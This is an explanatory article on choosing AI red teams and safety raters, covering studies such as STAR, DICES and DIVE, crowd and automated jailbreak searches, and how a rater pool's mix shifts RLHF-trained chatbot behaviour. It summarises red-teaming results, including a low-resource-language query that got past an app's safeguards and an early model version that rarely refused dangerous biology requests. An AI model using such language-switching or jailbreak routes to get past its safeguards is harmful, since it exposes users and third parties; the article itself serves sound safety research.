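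OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 system card for GPT-4, the safety report it published with the model, that its red teamers tended to have ties to English-speaking Western countries. The company thought this had probably influenced how they interpreted risks and probed the model's politics and values.

Anthropic's early red-teaming project (Ganguli and others, 2022) collected 38,961 attacks, mostly from crowdworkers. It left the red team to decide what "harmful" meant. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) reports that most red teamers in Anthropic's project and in Google's work on LaMDA were white, heterosexual and not disabled, even though the researchers had tried to recruit a diverse group.

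*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites research showing that most red teamers employed by companies have limited knowledge of languages, culture, history, law and ethics.

OpenAI's more recent *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by four private red-teaming organisations, which looked for jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. OpenAI had worked with such firms over several launches, so they knew its policies and safeguards and could refine their methods. But a team that returns for every launch may keep missing the same things.

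### What different teams looked for

Weidinger and colleagues, who work at Google, compared dialogues from three red-teaming exercises with conversations in which real users had flagged a model's behaviour as undesirable. The three exercises were their own, called STAR, the one that produced the 2022 Anthropic data, and a three-day public contest at the hacker convention DEF CON in 2023. They sampled between 3,000 and 4,000 dialogues from each source and grouped them by subject. The table shows the share of each sample that fell into five of the 20 groups.

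| Subject | Anthropic, 2022 | DEF CON, 2023 | STAR, 2024 | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Passwords and account security | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Racism | 2.0% | 2.1% | 16.2% | 1.7% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Image analysis and software | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 13.5% |

People at a hacker convention tried to get passwords, and Anthropic's crowdworkers asked for help with crimes. STAR's testers concentrated on race and gender because their instructions told them to. Letting people choose their own attacks did not make them cover a wider range, and Weidinger and colleagues suggest that they tend towards what is familiar or easy to exploit.

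The last two rows account for nearly 44% of what users flagged, and the red teams hardly covered them. The teams didn't necessarily miss 44% of the serious harms, because users may flag an answer when the code in it doesn't run, and the four sources involved different models. STAR's testers also couldn't upload files, though users of a real product often can. Still, a developer with a record of user complaints should show it to the red team before work starts.

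### Do members of affected groups find more?

STAR is unusual because it varied both who attacked the model and who judged the conversations. In January 2024, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a Google model, and 286 people judged the results. Many did both. A program wrote each red teamer's instructions by combining settings such as the rule to break, the type of use and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target. Members of the targeted group were to carry out half of those attacks and outsiders the other half.

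Membership made no clear difference to how often attackers succeeded. Insiders got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts and outsiders in 29%. For breaks of any rule, the figures were 41% and 35%. Both gaps could easily be due to chance.

Group membership made more difference to the judging. People from the targeted group decided that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with about 41% for outsiders. On stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, which are too close to show a real difference. For both rules together, insiders found a violation 45% of the time. The outsiders' figure is 30% in the paper's text but 38% or 39% in its tables, which fits the separate results better.

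Insiders more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to fault the model for not challenging a user's offensive remark, and more willing to accept an answer because it included a disclaimer. A developer that replaced outsiders with insiders would therefore get a somewhat stricter verdict on hate speech and a different list of problems to fix. Demographic differences also appear in ordinary labelling, where nobody is attacking the model.

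Affected groups may still be useful as attackers as well as judges, despite STAR's results. The instructions told every attacker which group to target, so outsiders didn't have to think of the harm themselves. Inside knowledge probably helps most with thinking of harms, and STAR wasn't designed to measure that benefit. All the participants also lived in the United States, and the researchers couldn't recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as they wanted.

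The detailed instructions uncovered a failure that a team testing race and gender separately could have missed. The model was no more likely to produce hate speech about one race or one gender than another, but it was more likely to repeat stereotypes about women of colour than about white men.

Asking affected people to attack a model also puts a burden on them, because they have to draw out abuse aimed at people like themselves and read it closely enough to grade it. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) points out that researchers have paid little attention to the psychological effects. STAR built in rest breaks and let participants opt out of tasks, which should be the minimum.

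### Nine countries, nine lists of harms

The Singapore challenge gives better evidence on who first thinks of a harm. IMDA and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online. Before testing four models, the experts gave examples of bias in their own countries and voted on which kinds worried them most. The discussion drew on an American benchmark whose nine categories do not include caste.

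The Indian experts put caste first. The South Korean experts added physical appearance. The Vietnamese experts chose age and worried about bias against the young, because Vietnamese society tends to treat older people as wiser. An American tester looking for age bias would probably have checked how the model treated older people.

The vote also left gaps. Disability and sexual orientation were on the list, but neither made any country's top three or became a main test category. Perhaps these biases are less pressing in all nine countries. But the experts may also have included few of the people these biases affect, and six experts per country can't represent everyone.

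During the in-person event, the experts flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. They accepted 49.2% of the flagged answers in English and 67.2% of those in regional languages. IMDA reads this as a sign that safeguards may be weaker outside English. But staff linked to IMDA scored the English answers, while an annotator appointed for each country scored the others, so stricter scoring in English could explain some or all of the gap. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) warn in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that success rates are often not comparable when the goals or the judges differ.

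The organisers avoided this difficulty in the next round. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes how more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. An attempt counted as a success only if the tester obtained a hidden code, so the scorer had almost no discretion. With one app, a tester needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get the data in English, but got it immediately by asking a simple question in Khmer.

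That is only one striking case, and the full results may be less dramatic. But it shows that a team's make-up can change the result even when everyone agrees on what counts as a failure. A team with no Khmer speaker might have reported that the app was fairly hard to break. IMDA officials quoted in the GovInsider news article *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* also warn that safeguards which look robust in English "can quietly fail" in other languages.

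### Specialists and crowds

Specialists are most useful where failures are dangerous and hard for a layperson to recognise. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, received access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026 and delivered its first findings four days later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, tested with some outer safeguards switched off, that rarely refused one class of dangerous biology request. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request, then released the model on November 17.

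Versions with full safeguards had always refused the requests, so the public was probably never exposed. OpenAI might also have found the problem without help. But a few days of specialist work fixed a weakness that ten general testers could easily have overlooked. However, specialists are scarce and tend to search their own field. They may also do worse under rigid instructions, and Weidinger and colleagues suggest giving them detailed prompts only as a starting point.

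Members of the public are much easier to recruit in large numbers. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs red-teaming contests, reported on a month-long challenge with the UK AI Security Institute. Participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times (about 3.4%). The prizes totaled $171,800, or less than $3 per success, but that excludes the cost of running the contest, and many of the successes may have been similar.

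The organisers had chosen the 44 harmful behaviours in advance. The crowd's attempts were therefore good evidence of whether determined people could elicit those behaviours, but participants had little reason to look for others. Prizes can also narrow the search, because people will repeat whatever earns money most easily.

Paying people for their time is slower. STAR took 3,236 hours of work, split almost evenly between attacking and judging, or about 12 minutes of each per conversation. But it gave even coverage of the groups the researchers had decided to test.

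### Automated attackers

An automated attacker is usually a language model that writes attacks on another model, often using that model's answers to improve its next attempt. It can try far more variations than a human team, without the lasting distress that reading harmful material can cause people.

The GPT-6 Astra system card reports results from both kinds of team. None of the four outside organisations found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's internal automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks, and the company then added protections against them.

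The two teams had different advantages, which may explain why the machines appeared to do better. The internal search could read the model's private reasoning and the rules behind its safeguards. The outside organisations saw only some feedback on what the safeguards had blocked, and they used automated tools as well as people. They may also have found weaker jailbreaks that didn't meet the criteria. An appointer can therefore learn more from the comparison about the value of access than about whether to hire people or buy computing time.

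Automation isn't necessarily cheap either. One part of OpenAI's search used about 200,000 hours on A100-class chips just to run the model under attack. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost $300,000.

Somebody has to tell an automated attacker what to aim for and what counts as success, and this is its main blind spot. It can produce a million prompts about gender bias and never raise caste unless its designers or its training lead it there. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) similarly argues that if a dataset of test prompts contains nothing about LGBTQ+ people, teenagers or migrants, the harms to those groups may go unexamined. One study it cites found that models gave speakers of African-American English less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgments than speakers of standard English. An attacker that writes only standard English would not reveal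 this.

A model can also learn to resist a familiar attacker without becoming much safer against others. OpenAI accounts for this in one of its tests by taking half of the attacks from an attacker that produced none of the training data. Anyone relying on automated results should ask whether the developer also tested the model against attackers not used in training.

It makes sense for people to find new kinds of failure and for machines to search each kind thoroughly. Ahmad and colleagues describe a version of this in which human testers write the first set of prompts and a model expands it. The testers still need to come from varied backgrounds, because the model will mostly extend what they thought of.

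### Assembling the team

Suppose a hospital in Singapore wants to test a chatbot for its patients. Before it recruits anyone, it should list the harms the chatbot could cause. The developer, the hospital's staff and several groups of patients should each write their own list, with examples, and the hospital should combine the lists. It can hold a vote on which harms to test most, but it shouldn't let the vote remove a severe harm that affects only a few people.

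The next step is to estimate how likely each candidate is to find each failure. One way is to give candidates an old version of the chatbot with known faults and count how many they find. The figures in this table are invented.

| Failure | Engineer 1 | Engineer 2 | Pharmacist | Malay-speaking nurse | Whole team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals another patient's records | 40% | 40% | 2% | 2% | 65% |
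| Recommends a dangerous dose | 5% | 5% | 50% | 20% | 64% |
| Misses an emergency described in Malay | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Talks down to older patients | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% | 13% |

The last row is the obvious gap. Adding an older patient with a 30% chance of noticing the problem would raise the team's chance to 39%. If the hospital can afford only four people, the patient could replace the second engineer, but the chance of finding a leak of records would fall to about 44%. The hospital has to decide which failure would be worse. The Malay row is also a concern because it depends on one person, who may be ill that week.

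The table can't show a harm that nobody listed. To look for those, the hospital could keep some time for free exploration and have two small teams with different backgrounds work separately. If one team finds 30 failures, the other finds 20, and 15 are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is:

30 × 20 / 15 = 40

Together the teams have found 35 failures, so about five remain. This estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all the failures are equally easy to find. If both teams share a blind spot, as two teams of engineers would, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

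Finally, the hospital should replace perhaps a third of the members for each major new version. Those who stay can check that old faults haven't returned. The newcomers should test for a day or two before reading the earlier reports, so that they don't just repeat the same approaches. The hospital should choose some of the newcomers to fill the weakest rows of the table, and have them add harms to the list as well as test for the ones already on it.

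## Recruiting raters and deciding which differences matter

A red team may have a dozen members, but training or testing a chatbot can take tens of thousands of labels, and nobody interviews everyone who supplies them. Instead, whoever chooses the evaluators decides where to recruit raters, which applicants to reject and which groups to balance. How much these decisions matter depends heavily on whether the outputs being rated are clear cases or close calls.

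### Sources of raters and screening tests

Crowd platforms such as Prolific let researchers quickly recruit hundreds of paid raters. These raters are people who have time for online piecework and accept the pay, and some countries have few of them. *PLURAL* (2026), a project on aligning models with values from around the world, used Prolific raters in India, Brazil and Japan to compare models. It couldn't run the same test in Malaysia or Zimbabwe because Prolific had too few participants there.

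Specialist vendors recruit raters to a client's specifications, but the client then depends on the vendor's records. Two vendors supplied most of the raters for *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, and for one group the vendor hadn't collected data on religion. India had 12 raters, four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English. The English group consisted of two Muslims, a Hindu and a Catholic, although about four-fifths of Indians are Hindu. A group of four can supply knowledge of a language and its insults but is too small to represent Indian opinion.

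Developers also use their own staff, who know the safety policy best and are the most likely to share the company's reading of it. A screening test can select outside raters who share that reading too. OpenAI used about 40 contractors in 2022 to align GPT-3, producing InstructGPT. It found candidates through the freelance site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI, and compared their labels on a set of examples with those of its own researchers. It looked for roughly 75% agreement, both on which texts were sensitive and on which answers were better. A candidate who missed obvious slurs would fail, but so might one who understood them and disagreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive.

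In this case the test may not have changed much. OpenAI also hired raters from the same sources who had not taken the test, and kept their labels out of the training data. These raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group, and the two groups had similar preferences between models. But the comparison covered answers in general, so it can't show whether screening changed raters' judgments on disputed safety cases.

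Pay can also discourage dissent. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, describes raters who avoid subjective answers because clients may reject work that departs from the instructions. Rejection costs the rater money and can bring penalties across the platform. High agreement among such raters may partly show that they have learned to guess what the client wants.

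OpenAI published a survey of its 2022 contractors. Of the 19 who answered, about three-quarters were under 35, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups. Published research rarely includes such details. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reviewed 1,062 candidate records and found only eight safety datasets that gave both the raters' demographics and their country. Anyone who buys labels should ask for both kinds of information, along with the screening test and the share of applicants who failed it.

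### Chatbot conversations: the DICES dataset

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has far more ratings per conversation than the usual three to five. In each conversation, a person tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, and raters judged the chatbot's last message. One part of the dataset has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the United States and India, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. The other has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 Americans.

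The largest gap was between the crowd and Google's own experts. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the 350 conversations. On 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and on 4% it was the other way round. The crowd was more lenient even though a rater's "yes" to any one of 16 safety questions counted as calling the conversation unsafe. A developer that replaced its experts with this crowd would therefore pass many more replies.

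*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) compared groups within the crowd, using 252 raters and all 1,340 conversations. The researchers first removed 31 unreliable raters. Warning signs included working very fast, giving the same answer every time and disagreeing with others unusually often. The researchers checked each flagged rater by hand. This mattered because someone who often disagrees may be careless or may hold a minority view.

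Their statistical model was a Bayesian multilevel regression, which in simplified form is:

rating = average + rater's strictness + conversation's harmfulness + group effects + leftover variation

Separating these terms keeps a few very strict women, for example, from making women in general look strict. Race or ethnicity alone made no clear difference. There was probably a gender difference, but the estimated chance that it was large was only 38%. Combinations of race and gender mattered more. East Asian women had about half the odds of White men of calling a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than White men or White women. The paper isn't a reliable guide to age, because its text and a figure caption contradict each other on the direction of the effect.

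Some conversations divided the groups sharply. In one, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully said it would be there when they got back. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues picked the example to illustrate disagreement, so it isn't typical, but a panel of only Black raters and a panel of only White raters would probably have reached opposite verdicts.

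### Generated images: the DIVE dataset

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) introduced DIVE, a similar dataset for image generators. They recruited 637 raters through Prolific in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Each of the 1,000 prompt-image pairs received 20 to 30 or more ratings on a five-point scale of harm.

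The researchers used rank tests, which estimate how often a rater from one group gives a higher score than a rater from another. A result of 0.5 means no difference. When raters scored how harmful an image was to themselves, women gave higher scores than men with a probability of 0.55, and Black raters gave higher scores than White raters with a probability of 0.57. Between Generation Z (aged 18 to 27) and Generation X (44 and over), the probability was 0.503. All three results were statistically significant, but the generational difference is too small to matter when choosing raters.

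Raters who shared certain combinations of traits formed more distinctive groups. Young Black raters agreed with one another nearly 1.4 times as much as they agreed with everyone else, the highest ratio in the study. For women as a whole, the ratio was 1.04.

Rastogi and colleagues then simulated ordinary safety checks. They drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and repeated this 100 times for every image. Of the 450 images in the bias category, the South Asian, Latino and Black groups each tended to fail 24 to 28 that the other raters passed, or about 6%. The researchers had favoured images on which trained raters had disagreed, so the share would probably be lower for a product's everyday output.

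### Age, politics and country in larger studies

The largest of these studies measured which model people preferred rather than what they considered unsafe. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two unnamed models at once and choose between them. The study covered 28 models. Its statistical model resembles the formula Buyl and colleagues used for priority weights, but also allows for ties and adjusts for each demographic group.

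A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Ranks can exaggerate such differences, because many of the lower-placed models had nearly equal scores, so a small change in preference could move one past several others. The study's authors work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that clients need varied raters.

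The same participants declared a tie 65% of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when asked which was better overall. Most ordinary conversations probably gave them little basis for judging those qualities. A developer who finds a large age gap in preferences can't safely assume that age will matter as much for safety labels.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 Americans and Germans to rate answers to gender-related prompts, using 1,761 prompt-answer pairs. They analyzed the ratings with an ordinal mixed regression, which handles five-point scales and allows for differences between individual raters. They report that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. Such regressions estimate odds, so the figure most likely means that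 men had 18% lower odds of giving a higher toxicity rating. On that reading, if half of women called an answer toxic, about 45% of men would.

Politics made no clear difference to the toxicity ratings, but conservatives rated the answers about 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did. Black raters rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White raters did. Balancing the rater pool by politics might therefore matter for a companion chatbot but make little difference to a toxicity filter.

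To test whether a rater's country matters, Saakyan and colleagues reanalysed the eight datasets they had found, including DICES and DIVE. They grouped countries into cultural zones by how people answer the World Values Survey, for instance on religion and self-expression. In six of the eight datasets, a multilevel regression predicted ratings significantly better once it included the rater's zone. They also estimated that about 10% of items were at risk of being rated safe if the pool didn't account for culture, even though raters from one part of the cultural map would find them unsafe.

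### How little the categories explain

Someone's demographic group is a weak predictor of how they will rate. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire et al., 2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, and recorded their demographics, values, empathy and experience of online abuse. In a mixed-effects regression, all these traits together explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%. The study used mostly borderline prompts and told people to follow their own values, which should have given personal traits a good chance to affect the ratings.

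Saakyan and colleagues' figures are also small. Demographics accounted for an average of 5.25% of the variance in raters' general strictness, and cultural zone for 5.08%. Differences in strictness are only one part of the variation in ratings. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) studied tweets that people had labelled for sexism and attributed 92% of the variance to differences between the tweets. Demographics and random error together made up the other 8%.

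Homan and colleagues report a seemingly much higher figure of nearly 30%, but this is the variance explained by all the predictors in their main model except the terms for individual raters and conversations. Those predictors included the phase of data collection, and the last phase used a new and more provocative set of conversations, so the 30% doesn't measure the share due to demographics alone.

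Members of the same group often disagree with one another as much as they disagree with outsiders, so hiring only women, for example, would not yield a single women's view. In D3, a dataset of texts that people in many countries rated for offensiveness, *GRASP* (2023) measured chance-corrected agreement of 0.110 among women and 0.108 between women and the other raters. Raters aged 30 to 50 agreed slightly less with their own group (0.089) than with the rest (0.104). In Ali and colleagues' data, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among men and 0.38 among women.

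Attempts to predict labels from group membership have had similar results. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) gave a model the raters' demographics, but this didn't significantly improve its predictions of each person's labels. *Who and What?* (2026) found that only about half the effects of rater characteristics appeared in both of two comparable analyses of the same texts. Its explanation is that much of the variation comes from particular people reacting to particular items.

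People also answer the same question differently at different times. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, had 19 people rate some DICES conversations twice, four months apart. Eleven changed at least ten answers, and one changed 3,199. Ten changes are few for someone who answered 25 questions about each conversation, but 3,199 is enough to cast doubt on anything that person's labels seemed to show about their group.

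### When a small difference decides the verdict

These low percentages are compatible with the sharp divisions over particular images and conversations. Suppose that two groups of equal size rate a borderline reply, and that 55% of group A and 45% of group B would call it unsafe. Group membership then explains only 1% of the variance in the labels:

variance between groups / total variance = 0.05² / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.01

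Yet the groups' majority verdicts differ, and larger panels show the difference more reliably. The table gives the chance that a panel drawn from each group votes "unsafe", both in this case and in a clearer one with the same ten-point gap.

| Reply | Would call it unsafe | Panel of 5 votes "unsafe" | Panel of 101 votes "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline, group A | 55% | 59% | 84% |
| Borderline, group B | 45% | 41% | 16% |
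| Clear, group A | 95% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| Clear, group B | 85% | 97% | Nearly 100% |

With five raters, luck affects the verdict more than the choice of group does. With 101, the choice of group largely determines the verdict on the borderline reply. For the clear reply, the choice of group hardly matters with either number of raters. Adding raters from the same group reduces the effect of luck but doesn't change the group's leaning.

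Statistical significance indicates only whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. With tens of thousands of ratings, as in DIVE, even a probability of 0.503 is statistically significant. Whoever appoints the raters needs to know how many items are close enough to the threshold for the gap to change their label. In about a quarter of the 990 DICES conversations, each side had between 15 and 25 of the 40 raters.

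The overall verdict also depends on its own threshold. Suppose a developer will release an image generator only if raters fail no more than 20% of its test images. If one pool of raters fails 10% and another fails 16%, the generator passes with both. If they fail 17% and 23%, the gap is still six points, but the generator passes only with the first pool.

### Instructions and employers

Two groups may also rate differently because they understood the task differently. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for such misunderstandings in the ratings of the 350 DICES conversations. For each rater, they fitted simple rules that predicted the rater's labels from features of the conversation, such as "the model changes the subject". They compared these rules with a set fitted to the expert labels.

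Some raters marked conversations as unsafe because the user said something harmful, even when the chatbot's reply was fine. They were supposed to judge only the reply, but the questionnaire may have confused them by first asking about the whole conversation. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had passed such replies, but the policy didn't clearly say how to treat them. Better instructions would correct the first group's mistake, but the other raters' objections showed gaps in the policy itself.

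Some differences between groups have causes other than misreading. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and the chatbot warmly changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it. The groups may disagree about how firmly a chatbot should correct people, or they may have made different assumptions because the policy doesn't cover changing the subject. The fitted rules show what a rater reacted to, but not why. Whoever appoints the raters can help distinguish these explanations by adding a sentence about changing the subject to the policy and asking both groups to rate the conversation again.

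DIVE tests the effect of wording more cleanly, because the same people answered two questions about the same images. When Rastogi and colleagues asked how harmful *others* would find an image, rather than how harmful the raters found it themselves, the probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man fell from 0.55 to 0.52. The corresponding probability for Black and White raters fell from 0.57 to 0.53. Since 0.5 would mean no difference between the groups, changing the question shrank both gaps by more than half.

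Employers can also tell raters which position to take. Business Insider reported in February 2025, from interviews and internal documents, that xAI had told workers training its Grok chatbot to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The training material also listed racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism among the subjects Grok should avoid unless a user raised them. If workers follow such instructions, a politically balanced pool could produce much the same labels as a one-sided one. Anyone judging a rater pool should therefore ask for the full instructions and the rules for rejecting work, as well as the demographic breakdown.

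### Choosing what to stratify by

Stratifying a pool of raters means dividing it into groups and recruiting a set number from each. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, recommend first naming the population whose judgments are supposed to count. The description needs to be specific enough to recruit from, such as "adults in the four countries where the product will launch" rather than "people in general." They consider demographic categories most defensible for defining that population and checking who is missing, and they warn against assuming that everyone in a group shares one view.

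The content being rated should determine which demographic categories to balance. The DIVE results support balancing ethnicity for images that may carry racial bias, but give almost no reason to balance age for violent or sexual images. A product for several countries needs raters from each of them. If no study covers the product, whoever chooses the raters can run a pilot with a few dozen borderline items and keep the categories in which different groups reach different verdicts.

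Each added category multiplies the number of groups. DIVE needed 637 people for 30 groups, or about 21 per group. Dividing each group by five religions would make 150 groups and require nearly 3,200 people to keep them the same size. With fewer people per group, an apparent difference could easily come from two or three unusual raters. It is usually better to balance two or three categories well and record the others.

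A balanced pool also gives small groups more weight than they have in the population. If the Black and White raters in the lynching example counted equally, 53% would call the reply unsafe. If Black people made up 10% of the users and White people the rest, the weighted figure would be about 39%, and the majority verdict would change to safe. Whoever appoints the raters should decide which weighting to use before seeing the labels.

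Several other things are worth measuring because the evidence suggests that they predict ratings better than most demographic categories do. In Li and colleagues' study, experience of online toxicity and frequent social media use were the strongest predictors of high harm ratings. Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier work in which moral values and a rater's own habits predicted safety labels better than demographics did. An appointer can easily measure habits by giving everyone the same 20 items at the start, and check consistency by repeating a few later. A short quiz on the instructions would identify raters who are judging the wrong part of the conversation. The quiz should include only questions that the instructions settle. Otherwise it becomes another test of agreement with the developer.

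Relevant experience matters more than representativeness when most people would misunderstand the output. Munir and colleagues describe a study of tweets from vulnerable communities in Chicago, in which student raters saw less aggression than members of those communities did. The community members could better recognise threats made in local slang. They may also have flagged more tweets because they wanted to protect their neighbours, and a false alarm does harm if it brings a teenager to the attention of the police. Their explanations of what a tweet means deserve more weight than the students' guesses, but how much risk justifies an alarm is a separate question, and the answer affects other people too.

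The Singapore hospital from the red-team example could divide its labelling this way. Pharmacists would judge whether a dose is dangerous, and older patients would judge whether a reply is condescending to them. A cross-section of the hospital's patients would judge how readily the chatbot should send someone to the emergency department, because patients would bear the consequences of both unnecessary trips and missed emergencies.

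## How the rater pool shapes the trained model

Training can turn a small difference between two groups of raters into a large difference in how a chatbot behaves. RLHF pushes the model towards the reply that raters chose more often, rather than producing each reply as often as they chose it. The developer controls how hard it pushes.

### From choices to replies

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether they can take a friend's leftover antibiotics. A cautious reply says no and refers them to a doctor. A frank reply explains what could go wrong, says which infections antibiotics can't treat, and leaves the decision to the user. Each rater reads both replies and picks one.

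The reward model has to turn these choices into a score, or reward, for each reply. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use this version, where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards:

probability of choosing reply 1 over reply 2 = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable. With many choices between the same two replies, the best fit is the gap that predicts the observed split exactly:

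reward gap = ln(share choosing reply 1 / share choosing reply 2)

The developer then trains the chatbot to maximise:

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

KL divergence measures how far the chatbot's probabilities for its possible replies have moved from where they started. The weight β sets how closely the chatbot must stay to its starting point, so a low β lets it move a long way for a small gain in reward. Let s be a reply's probability before training and q its probability afterwards. Training has reached the optimum when shifting a little probability from one reply to the other gains nothing, which happens when:

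r₁ − β ln(q₁ / s₁) = r₂ − β ln(q₂ / s₂)

Rearranging this gives the new odds:

q₁ / q₂ = (s₁ / s₂) × e^((r₁ − r₂) / β)

Training multiplies the odds of the better-rewarded reply by e^(reward gap / β). Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the chatbot directly on raters' choices without a separate reward model, but it aims at the same optimum. They set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarising forum posts.

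### What ten raters in a hundred can do

Suppose raters in group A pick the cautious reply 70% of the time and raters in group B pick it 20% of the time. If a share *a* of the labels comes from group A, then:

share of choices won by the cautious reply = 0.7a + 0.2(1 − a)

A pool that is 60% A splits evenly between the two replies. The table shows what happens when A's share is above or below 60%, if the chatbot was equally likely to give either reply before training.

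| Labels from group A | Choices won by the cautious reply | Reward gap | Chatbot gives the cautious reply, β = 0.5 | Chatbot gives the cautious reply, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 | 40% | 12% |
| 55% | 47.5% | −0.10 | 45% | 27% |
| 60% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 65% | 52.5% | +0.10 | 55% | 73% |
| 70% | 55% | +0.20 | 60% | 88% |
| 80% | 60% | +0.41 | 69% | 98% |

With β at 0.1, a developer that hires 70 raters from A and 30 from B gets a chatbot that is cautious 88% of the time. If it hires 50 from each, the figure is 12%. Each group's opinions and instructions are the same in both cases. The difference is large because dividing by 0.1 raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. With β at 1, the chatbot would reproduce the raters' split.

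The pool's make-up depends on how many labels each group produces rather than how many raters it has. If group A supplies 60% of the raters but works faster and produces 70% of the labels, the chatbot ends up at 88%. Anyone checking a rater pool should therefore ask for the breakdown by label as well as by person.

As with majority votes, the mix hardly matters when both groups clearly prefer the same reply.

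Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly. Developers rarely collect hundreds of choices on one pair of replies, so the reward model estimates most gaps from choices on similar prompts. They may also stop training before it reaches the optimum. Buyl and colleagues' results suggest that some of the raters' priorities are lost along the way, since their reward models ranked principles much as the human raters did but the chatbots trained with those reward models did not.

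The starting odds are rarely even, either. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared pairs of replies from two small language models and found that the starting model often considered one reply far more probable than the other. One possible reason is length, because a reply's probability falls with every word added. If the antibiotics chatbot starts out cautious only 10% of the time, the pool that is 70% A raises this only to 45%. The frank reply remains more common even though most raters' choices went against it. The people who selected the text for the earlier stages of training have therefore influenced the result too.

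### Should a chatbot match its raters' split?

Xiao and colleagues think a chatbot should give each reply about as often as raters prefer it. They point out that without a penalty for moving away from the original model, a 51% to 49% split among raters would lead the chatbot to give the majority's reply every time. They call it "preference collapse" when training leaves a minority's preferences with almost no weight. Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a term that encourages varied replies. In tests on two models, it reduced the mismatch between the chatbot's preferences and the reward model's by 29% and 41%.

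Matching the raters' split of opinion is a poor aim for factual questions. Rafailov and colleagues note that if half of people believe a misconception, nobody wants a chatbot that asserts it half the time. Even on questions of taste or caution, matching gives many users a reply they wouldn't have chosen, because a chatbot that gives the cautious reply to a random half of its users will give it to many who wanted the frank one. Matching does help whoever appoints the raters, because a small error in the mix of the pool then causes only a small error in the chatbot.

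### Pooled choices and the Borda count

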